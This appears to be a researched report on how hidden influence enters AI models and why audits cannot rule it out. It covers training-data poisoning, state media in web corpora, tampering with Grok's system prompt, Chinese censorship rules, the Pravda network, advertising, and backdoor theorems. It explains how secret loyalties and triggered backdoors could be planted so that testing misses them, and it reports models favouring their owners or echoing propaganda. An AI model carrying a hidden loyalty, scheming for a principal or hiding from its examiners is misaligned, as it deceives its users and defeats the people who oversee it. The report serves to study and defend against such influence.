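# Showing that an AI model is free of hidden outside influence: audits, open models and sovereign development

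## What counts as hidden influence on an AI model, and where it can enter

Hidden influence on an AI model means shaping its behaviour to serve some party's interest without telling the people who use or oversee it. That party could be a government, the company that owns the model, a single executive, a supplier or an advertiser. People use large AI models to answer questions, write software and draft policy papers, but they cannot see why a model answers as it does. Much already depends on such models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, puts the share of federal employees who use AI daily or several times a week at 64%.

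A developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model and decides how it behaves, cannot show that nobody has influenced the model in this way just by letting outsiders read it. Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, so someone with access to the code can read them. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. None of these numbers can be read as an instruction such as "favour this company". Outsiders therefore have to ask how the weights were produced, how the finished model behaves, and what else stands between the model and its users.

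### From web pages to weights

Work on a model starts with data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers gather text from across the internet, clean it, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want. Anyone who publishes a web page may get text into the training data, and at least one person has already planted a backdoor this way. Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray" because the planted text may not survive the filters or have the intended effect.

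States influence the same stage on a far larger scale, sometimes without intending to. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long word sequences that also appear in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

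The team then trained Llama 2 13B, a small model with public weights, further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the shift comes from training on Chinese text in general. Small languages seem even more exposed. In Uyghur, state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles.

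The people who filter a model's training data also influence the model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers deliberately filtered out Russian state propaganda, citing among other things a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. This was a political choice, which they disclosed. The choice of languages matters as well. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English and so may reflect the outlook of Russian texts more strongly than a model with a wider mix of languages.

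In pre-training, the developer runs all this text through the model and adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Some developers rent their chips instead of owning them, so a supplier controls the machines during training. An employee who can alter the data or quietly weaken the filter could also influence the model.

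Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the kinds of answer it should give more often. Most of this material is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need an insider's help. They also suspect that developers, having focused on outside attackers, vet this material less carefully than web text. Insiders range from the engineers who handle the data to executives who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A government that wanted to influence the model's answers could pressure any of them.

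Hidden influence can also enter post-training in less obvious ways. If a developer trains on user feedback, a coordinated group can give a "thumbs up" to the answers it wants to see more of. Developers also increasingly train on text that other AI models wrote, so a compromised model could pass its biases on to models trained on its text.

### From weights to an answer

Users always reach a model's weights through other software. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. The company usually also adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the user's question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, ranks OpenAI's own system messages above those of a business that has built an application on the model, and the business's messages above the user's. Users typically see neither kind,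 and even the business may not know that OpenAI's message exists.

So an owner can use a few sentences to change what millions of people read, without any training, and can remove those sentences just as fast. xAI has acknowledged that a change to the software behind its Grok chatbot steered it towards a particular political topic. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. It adds that its rules describe the model and not the whole product, which includes memory, monitoring and other layers.

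Many systems also retrieve web pages and give them to the model along with the question. OpenAI gives such text no authority by default, so the model should ignore any commands in it. But if a planted page is among the few the model reads before answering, the model can repeat the page's claims without being commanded to. An outsider can therefore influence the model's answers months after its training ended.

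An advertiser has a harder time influencing a model, except through its owner. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some US users, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence the answers. This is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, and users can do little to verify it by reading the answers.

The last stage is serving, when a data centre runs the model and sends back its replies. Whoever controls the servers could swap the weights for a doctored copy or secretly add a line to the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such swaps than about crude edits to the weights, which cause a sudden drop in performance. Developers also keep fine-tuning models and connecting them to new sources after release, so an inspection from last month may cover a version no longer in use.

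How much of this an outsider can examine depends on their access. Black-box access lets them only send a model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect and modify its weights and internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor and expect white-box methods to do better. But examining the weights on a private machine doesn't show what the company adds to the model's input in its public product, such as a hidden prompt or retrieved pages. Questioning ChatGPT through its website tests the model and these additions together, though the tester can't tell which part produced an answer.

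### Which influence is undue

Every model carries somebody's influence, because somebody had to decide what it refuses and how it handles political arguments. Published rules, laws and declared design choices are legitimate in the sense that people can find them and object to them. OpenAI, for example, promises in its *Model Spec* to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including those made through system messages or because of local law, though it adds that the public text may not include every detail.

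Influence becomes undue when someone conceals it, exerts it without authority, or forces it on the developer. Often only some of these faults are present. A rogue engineer who plants a bias acts in secret and without authority, while an owner who orders the same change has the authority, but users are no better off. In its published principles for its Claude models, Anthropic judges power by whether it was gained through a fair process, is subject to accountability, and is exercised openly. The company counts hidden loyalties and backdoors in AI systems as illegitimate, and it wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power even when Anthropic itself asks.

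China's rules on generative AI show why people dispute what counts as hidden influence. A public law can disclose that an influence exists without disclosing it to the person reading a particular answer. The rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese official can correctly say that this is a law anyone can look up. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* is also right to call the result censorship, meaning restrictions that a government compels companies to carry out. But someone in Brazil who asks such a model about Chinese politics may never have heard of the law, and the answer need not show where something is missing.

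Disclosing an influence also does not make it legitimate, since a company can disclose one that the public would reject in a vote. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that Anthropic's framing of its principles overstates their legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape the model really lies.

The scripted news that Waight and colleagues traced fits none of these categories well. Nobody tampered with a model or deceived its developer, and the researchers believe the effect has so far been unintentional. Yet the text serves a government's interest, and when it appears in a model's answer, the user can't see whose text it was.

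### Integrity and the grades of subversion

Much of what is at stake falls under what security specialists call integrity, which means that nobody has corrupted a system or its data. They distinguish it from confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and availability (the system works when people need it). For AI, Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour, and they apply it to the weights, the training data and the machines that train and run the model. Including secret modifications matters because a model's owner could authorise one. A common integrity check compares a file with an approved reference copy, which detects an intruder's changes but not changes that were already in the reference copy when the owner approved it.

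Sabotage is an attack meant only to make a model worse, and performance tests tend to reveal it. In subversion, the attacker makes the model serve the attacker's aims. Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three grades.

Systematic bias is the mildest form of influence. The model has a consistent slant, say towards the Chinese Communist Party. Because the slant isn't concealed, an evaluator can find it by asking plenty of political questions, though removing it is harder. Whether a model is biased is also open to dispute, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

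A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. Testers who never show it the marking will see only normal behaviour.

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular party, the principal. In the sophisticated form that Banerjee and Aarne fear most, the model needs no trigger and schemes for its principal whenever it has an opportunity. The attack may be the same as one that plants a backdoor, but its effect could depend on the model's ability, since poisoned data that gives a weak model a bias might give a strong one a goal to pursue. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for this but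 might soon acquire both, and stronger models have since replaced those.

### The two dimensions of a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term more broadly, so that it takes in narrow, trigger-bound loyalties as well. They set it against overt loyalty, such as a directive in a company's published rules, which regulators, customers and critics can possibly deal with because they can see it. (Overt loyalty can still be dangerous. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders as a risk separate from secret loyalties.)

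Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues use. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty switches on, from a single trigger that the attacker chose to a model that continually judges for itself whether the moment is right. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one act fixed in advance to whatever it thinks would serve the principal best. Suppose that the principal is a firm that makes military radios:

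| | The action is fixed | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **A trigger activates it** | On reading a code word, the model inserts one particular security flaw | On reading the code word, it does whatever would help the firm in that task |
| **The model judges when to act** | Whenever it thinks a purchase is at stake, it ranks the firm's radios first | In any task at all, it looks for ways to help the firm and picks the means |

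The top left cell is a backdoor that serves a particular principal. A backdoor that unlocks forbidden answers for anyone who knows the password doesn't, so it isn't a loyalty.

What makes a loyalty hard to detect differs from cell to cell. One that depends on a trigger stays hidden because no examiner types the code word. A loyalty in the bottom row acts more often, which gives examiners more to find unless the model can recognise a test. It may also be difficult to build. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that training can cause behaviour nobody intended. For example, models trained only on insecure code endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. Similar side effects could expose a clumsily made loyalty.

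### Five claims a developer might make

"Our model is free of hidden influence" is too vague to check. A developer could break it into five claims:

- **Claim A:** the model in use is the one that examiners examined.
- **Claim B:** the developer trained it on these data, by these steps.
- **Claim C:** it does not favour a certain named party.
- **Claim D:** it favours no undisclosed party at all.
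- **Claim E:** no outside body has pressed the developer to shape it.

Claims A and B concern files, machines and records. Proving them would rule out much tampering, such as a swapped model or an undocumented round of training, but the model could still be disloyal. A developer that had trained a loyalty of its choosing into a model could serve exactly that model to everyone and prove claim A without lying.

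Claim C is about how the model behaves towards a named party, so testers can compare how it treats that party with how it treats similar ones. The claim can also be false without any deliberate attempt to influence the model, for example if the model absorbed a government's scripted news from the open web. Claim D covers every possible principal and every possible trigger, and no finite list of test questions can cover them all.

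Claim E is about people. An official's demand by telephone may leave no trace in the weights, and the official may have the power to forbid the developer to mention it. The claim also doesn't depend on what the model finally does. A developer that refused such a demand could truthfully make claim D but not claim E.

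## Known cases of outside influence on deployed models

### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and runs it on X, Musk's social network. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies, according to a company statement reprinted by IT-Online, a South African news site.

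By xAI's own account, someone steered Grok's answers on purpose, but the public still doesn't know who did it or for whose benefit. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not say who made the change or how. Grok told users that its prompt contained instructions to treat the genocide as real and to mention it even when the question was unrelated, but chatbots often make up accounts of their own instructions.

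xAI had offered a similar explanation in February, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls. That time Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, so it is easy to see whom the change favoured. Igor Babuschkin of xAI put it down to an employee who thought the change would help and had asked nobody. If that is true, Musk did not order the change, and it served him anyway.

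After the May incident, xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appears nowhere in the history of published prompts, which xAI was uploading by hand.

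When users asked Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, for its opinion on a controversial question, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. The data scientist Jeremy Howard documented this with a question about Israel and Palestine, and MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views. In another post, *Grok* (2025), Willison describes getting the same behaviour on a first attempt. Asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and replied "Israel". Users could see this because Grok displays its searches and a summary of its reasoning.

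Willison doubted the obvious explanation, a hidden instruction, because Grok readily printed its system prompt, which contained no such order and called for sources from all sides. He guessed that Grok looks for Musk's view when a user demands an opinion because it "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. Two other results fit this guess. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran ordinary searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

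Willison thought there was a "good chance" that nobody had intended the behaviour. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation. Willison reported that, to fix the problem, xAI had added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites Grok as a deployed model that systematically consulted Musk's views. The behaviour fairly illustrates what a loyalty might look like, but the searches were visible, and nobody has shown that xAI intended them. They seem more likely to have been an accident, since a small change of wording made them disappear. Even if the system prompt didn't tell Grok to consult Musk's views, though, xAI could have intended the behaviour. Grok might have run the same searches if xAI had rewarded agreement with Musk during post-training, which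 outsiders can't inspect.

### Chinese models and the rules behind them

The Chinese government has put its intended influence on AI models in writing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they launch.

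*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, explains how the assessment works. A developer submits a test of 2,000 questions on the risks listed in the technical standards, including violations of core socialist values. The model must refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, which the companies most likely write themselves. Developers also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

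*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each model every question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 3% of the time. When DeepSeek did answer, about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

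To check whether the refusals simply came from training on Chinese text, which censors have already thinned out, the researchers asked the same questions in English. All the models refused somewhat less, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between languages. The two groups also behaved more alike on less sensitive topics, so a general lack of skill isn't a good explanation either. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the test that predates the rules, refused least. These results are evidence that the rules caused the refusals, though the researchers caution that a comparison of this kind can't prove it.

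The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run its own tests. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that its answers in Chinese agreed with an average of about 26% of the Party's talking points, similar to the share for an older DeepSeek model. The average was only 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

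CAISI is not neutral. A White House plan ordered these evaluations, and when the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The numbers may still be right, and academics without such a mandate found the same tendency. But a government can also choose what to test and when to publish. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and that the results then stayed at the Commerce Department for months. The same article, which argues for restricting Chinese models, asserts that CAISI has found them more aligned with the Party with every new release, but Kimi K2 Thinking's score in Chinese was no higher than the older DeepSeek model's.

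Public results have recently become scarce. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, covers capabilities, hacking and safeguards but has no section on censorship. In August 2026 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings.

### Influence that reaches past its subject

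The CEIAS test shows that the rules affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. It put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities to four Chinese models. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its English answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. The rates hardly depended on which country the question was about. On the ten most affected topics, Chinese talking points substantially took over 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

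These figures are tentative because the author asked each question only once per language and had Claude, an American model, score the answers. The author also sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to various hosts. Some hosts may add their own prompts or run altered versions, so the bare weights might answer differently.

The security company CrowdStrike found a less visible effect in code written by DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and a politically sensitive detail in the request, such as a mention of Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to half. This could be deliberate or an unintended side effect of training, and CrowdStrike's measurements alone don't show which.

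Whether censorship survives when other companies build on a Chinese model seems to depend on how they do it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a method called distillation. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, but the new model described "internment-type facilities". Across 152 pairs of prompts, the censorship did not carry over. However, the experiment covered only one pairing of models, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Censorship appears to have survived in a Ugandan chatbot made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3, which means adjusting its existing weights. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection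 of Rights*, the chatbot echoes Beijing's narratives and softens criticism of Uganda's own government.

Models that no Chinese regulator has approved lean the same way when people use them in Chinese. Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models as they had Llama 2, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on newer models and found the same tilt in every one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages.

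Osmonbekov also describes tests by the Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited laws against insulting a monarch when refusing, though these did not apply to the person asking. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid the problem. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Neither set of tests shows that Beijing or any other government manipulated these companies.

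### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Very little of its content would interest human readers, and some researchers believe it is really aimed at machines. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. BGNES's *Russian misinformation infects AI chatbots* reports that all ten did so at least once and that seven cited the network's articles directly. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's view that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve. This practice is known as "LLM grooming".

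*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, disputes both NewsGuard's figure and the explanation for it. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one to allow for chance. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the link to support the falsehood. The researchers object that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had grouped claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation.

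They also found that nearly all the prompts that produced the links were about narrow claims that hardly anyone except Pravda had written about, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds Pravda's page because there is little else to find. The researchers call this a data void and think it explains the results better than grooming does.

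The two explanations are compatible. Someone who wants to plant a claim has good reason to choose a topic that reputable outlets ignore, and the data-void study acknowledges that people can create such voids artificially. The study does weaken the idea that the network has broadly changed what chatbots say, though it was small and in English only. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users get such answers, because both teams built their questions around the network's own stories.

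The Pravda network may also reach models indirectly, through other sites that link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that links to the network's sites had multiplied on Wikipedia and X since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. As with Chinese state media, blocking the network's own sites would not keep its claims out of models.

A later study by Demos, a British think tank, suggests that the weakness remains. Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU and the US. Its researchers asked five companies' models about the claims in English, German and French. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers treated the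 group's material in a way that could serve propaganda. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was sanctioned, and about half rejected or debunked the claim. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the group as evidence for the claim that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian army warehouses.

OpenAI replied that it had since retired that model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral, the French company, similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. Both have a point, because a product adds safeguards that a raw model lacks, but other companies build their own products on those raw models.

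### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged that the company will not accept money to influence an answer. By August 2026, OpenAI had extended its ads from the US to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads, and it keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics.

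*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the different promises other companies make. Anthropic says Claude will carry no ads or unrequested product placements. Perplexity, an AI search company, says advertisers cannot pay to appear among the products it lists. Meta's official documents do not disclose any paid placement in its assistant's answers.

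Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. OpenAI supports its promise by reporting that ads have had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but those metrics measure whether users trust the answers, and users would also trust a biased answer if they didn't notice the bias. OpenAI mentions no outside auditor in the announcement. A researcher could compare answers on the free tier, which has ads, with answers on a paid tier that has none. But a difference might come from the tiers' other features, and the comparison would miss a bias that affects both.

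Experiments show that models will push products when set up to do so. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier study of sponsored recommendations on twelve models. The effect disappeared on every model when the user added a counter-instruction of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one), except for harmful sponsored products. A shopper who suspects a chatbot of pushing products may find this useful, but it doesn't show whether any company has instructed its chatbot to do so.

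Advertisers can also try to influence answers without paying the chatbot's owner. A growing industry offers "generative engine optimisation", which means writing or editing web content so that AI systems will draw on it. Hannah Perry of Demos says that this includes editing existing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. OpenAI could keep its promise about ads and still serve answers that a marketing firm had shaped. The Demos researchers warn that the same techniques would suit a propagandist, though they do not accuse these firms of working for governments.

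### Why the known cases were easy to spot

Most of these cases came to light because the influence was crude enough to show in a single screenshot. Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it, and it displayed its searches for Musk's posts. Kimi answered a question about Australia with a paragraph about China. Chatbots that relied on Pravda often linked to it.

Subtler influence is hard to spot in a single screenshot. An answer in Chinese that slightly favors the Chinese government looks unremarkable until someone compares it with the English answer to the same question. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems show a similar bias by playing down controversies about the companies that created them.

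Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, shows that a political slant may be hard to notice. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Grokipedia and Wikipedia describe an Ohio governor signing an abortion law. Grokipedia introduces the governor as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which few readers would report as propaganda. Yet a program that classifies political text rated that sentence as almost certainly conservative and Wikipedia's as almost certainly not. The slant might reflect favouritism towards a party, a general exaggeration of ideology, or Musk's own politics. It can also spread through other AI systems, which had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

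The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common subtle influence is. It may be rare, or people may seldom make the comparisons that would reveal it. For example, if a model recommended one firm's radios slightly more often than they deserved, no single buyer would have reason to complain.

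## Why testing cannot prove that influence is absent

A buyer who suspects that a chatbot slightly favours one firm's radios could ask it for thousands of recommendations and count how often that firm comes first. This is a good way to check claim C, which names a party, but no amount of such testing can establish claim D, which covers every undisclosed party. A test tries only some inputs, and hidden influence may appear only on others. The inputs that trigger an ordinary software bug are a matter of chance, but someone who plants hidden influence can choose inputs that testers are unlikely to try.

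### What ten thousand clean tests are worth

Suppose first that no one chooses which conversations a model misbehaves in, and that it misbehaves in a fixed share p of them. The chance that n independent tests are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A long clean record is unlikely if p is large, so the tester can rule out large values. By convention, these are the values for which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a cutoff for p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

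Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above 3%, with 95% confidence.

For a model that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the model holds a billion conversations a day, the tests are compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero. The tester would need three billion clean tests, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic, to lower the limit to one failure a day.

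Models answer with some randomness, so testers may have to repeat even the right question many times to see a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. The same paper estimates such rates with 5% of the samples that plain repetition would take. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each query is to set off a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to as many as a thousand times more queries than were tested. These methods suit failures that become gradually more likely as the input changes. They are much less useful against a planted trigger, because a model can behave perfectly on everything that resembles the trigger, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

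The 3/n bound also depends on conditions that real tests seldom meet. The tests have to be independent, and 10,000 rewordings of the same fifty questions provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. The grader has to recognise a failure, which is hard when the failure is a slightly slanted recommendation. Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use, because the bound applies only to the kind of conversation the tester sampled. Ten thousand clean answers in English are weak evidence that answers in Mandarin will be clean, as the CEIAS test of Chinese models showed.

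A developer can make tests more like real use by basing them on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI describes removing identifying details from recent conversations and having a new model respond in them before its release. Outsiders can't easily copy this because they don't have the conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that the method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough, so it runs into the 3/n limit like any other sampling.

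### Searching for a trigger

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor triggered by a string of eight characters, each a lowercase letter, a capital letter or a digit. There are 62^8 such strings, or about 2.2 × 10^14. A tester who tested a thousand every second would need almost 7,000 years to try them all. Ten thousand random tries would have about a 1 in 22 billion chance of including the trigger.

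A clean result is therefore almost no evidence against this backdoor. A model without it would pass all 10,000 tests, and a model with it would almost certainly pass them too, so a tester who suspected a backdoor beforehand should suspect it almost as much afterwards. The 0.03% bound still holds, but it only limits how often the trigger turns up by chance, and the person who planted the backdoor can type the trigger whenever they choose.

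In this example the tester knows the trigger's length and which characters it uses, but in practice the trigger could be anything the model can recognise. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists published attacks in which the trigger was a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words. Instead of searching at random, a tester with the weights can look for inputs to which the model reacts oddly. Experiments can measure how often such methods succeed, but whether any method could be sure to succeed is a theoretical question.

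### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some settings no test can show that a model is free of backdoors. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company has kept a secret key that tells it how to change a few insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this as a service to applicants.

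The paper has two main results. The first applies when the bank has only black-box access. The company can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and no efficient test will find an input on which the doctored model and the original differ. The second applies when the bank also has the weights and the training data, and the company has to follow a prescribed training method. For certain simple kinds of model, the bank still can't tell a doctored model from one without a backdoor.

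"Efficient" here means that a method's running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The theorem also assumes that certain mathematical problems, of the kind cryptography depends on, have no efficient solution. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it, and the guarantee would no longer hold if such a solution existed.

The second result is more alarming but also narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of computation between input and output, whereas large language models have dozens. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in one of the result's two constructions, the secret key gives no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find stronger ways to fool the model.

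Their own theorem removes both limits for a class of deeper networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the doctored models from honest ones, yet whoever holds the key can find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which nobody else can do efficiently. This ability might help get something past a filter, but it would not make a model work for a principal. The theorem also requires conditions that ordinary language models don't meet, including a first layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. An earlier extension covers a class of language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

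These theorems rule out a universal inspection that could certify any model from any developer as free of hidden influence. None of them covers a commercial language model trained in the usual way.

### Replies to the theorem

One response is to remove the backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original theorem, compare this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two answers, which cancels out u. Because each question now looks random, it will seldom be one the program gets wrong, and the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and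 take the majority answer.

The method works only if the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. However, a request to draft a procurement policy has no such pattern, and often no single correct answer.

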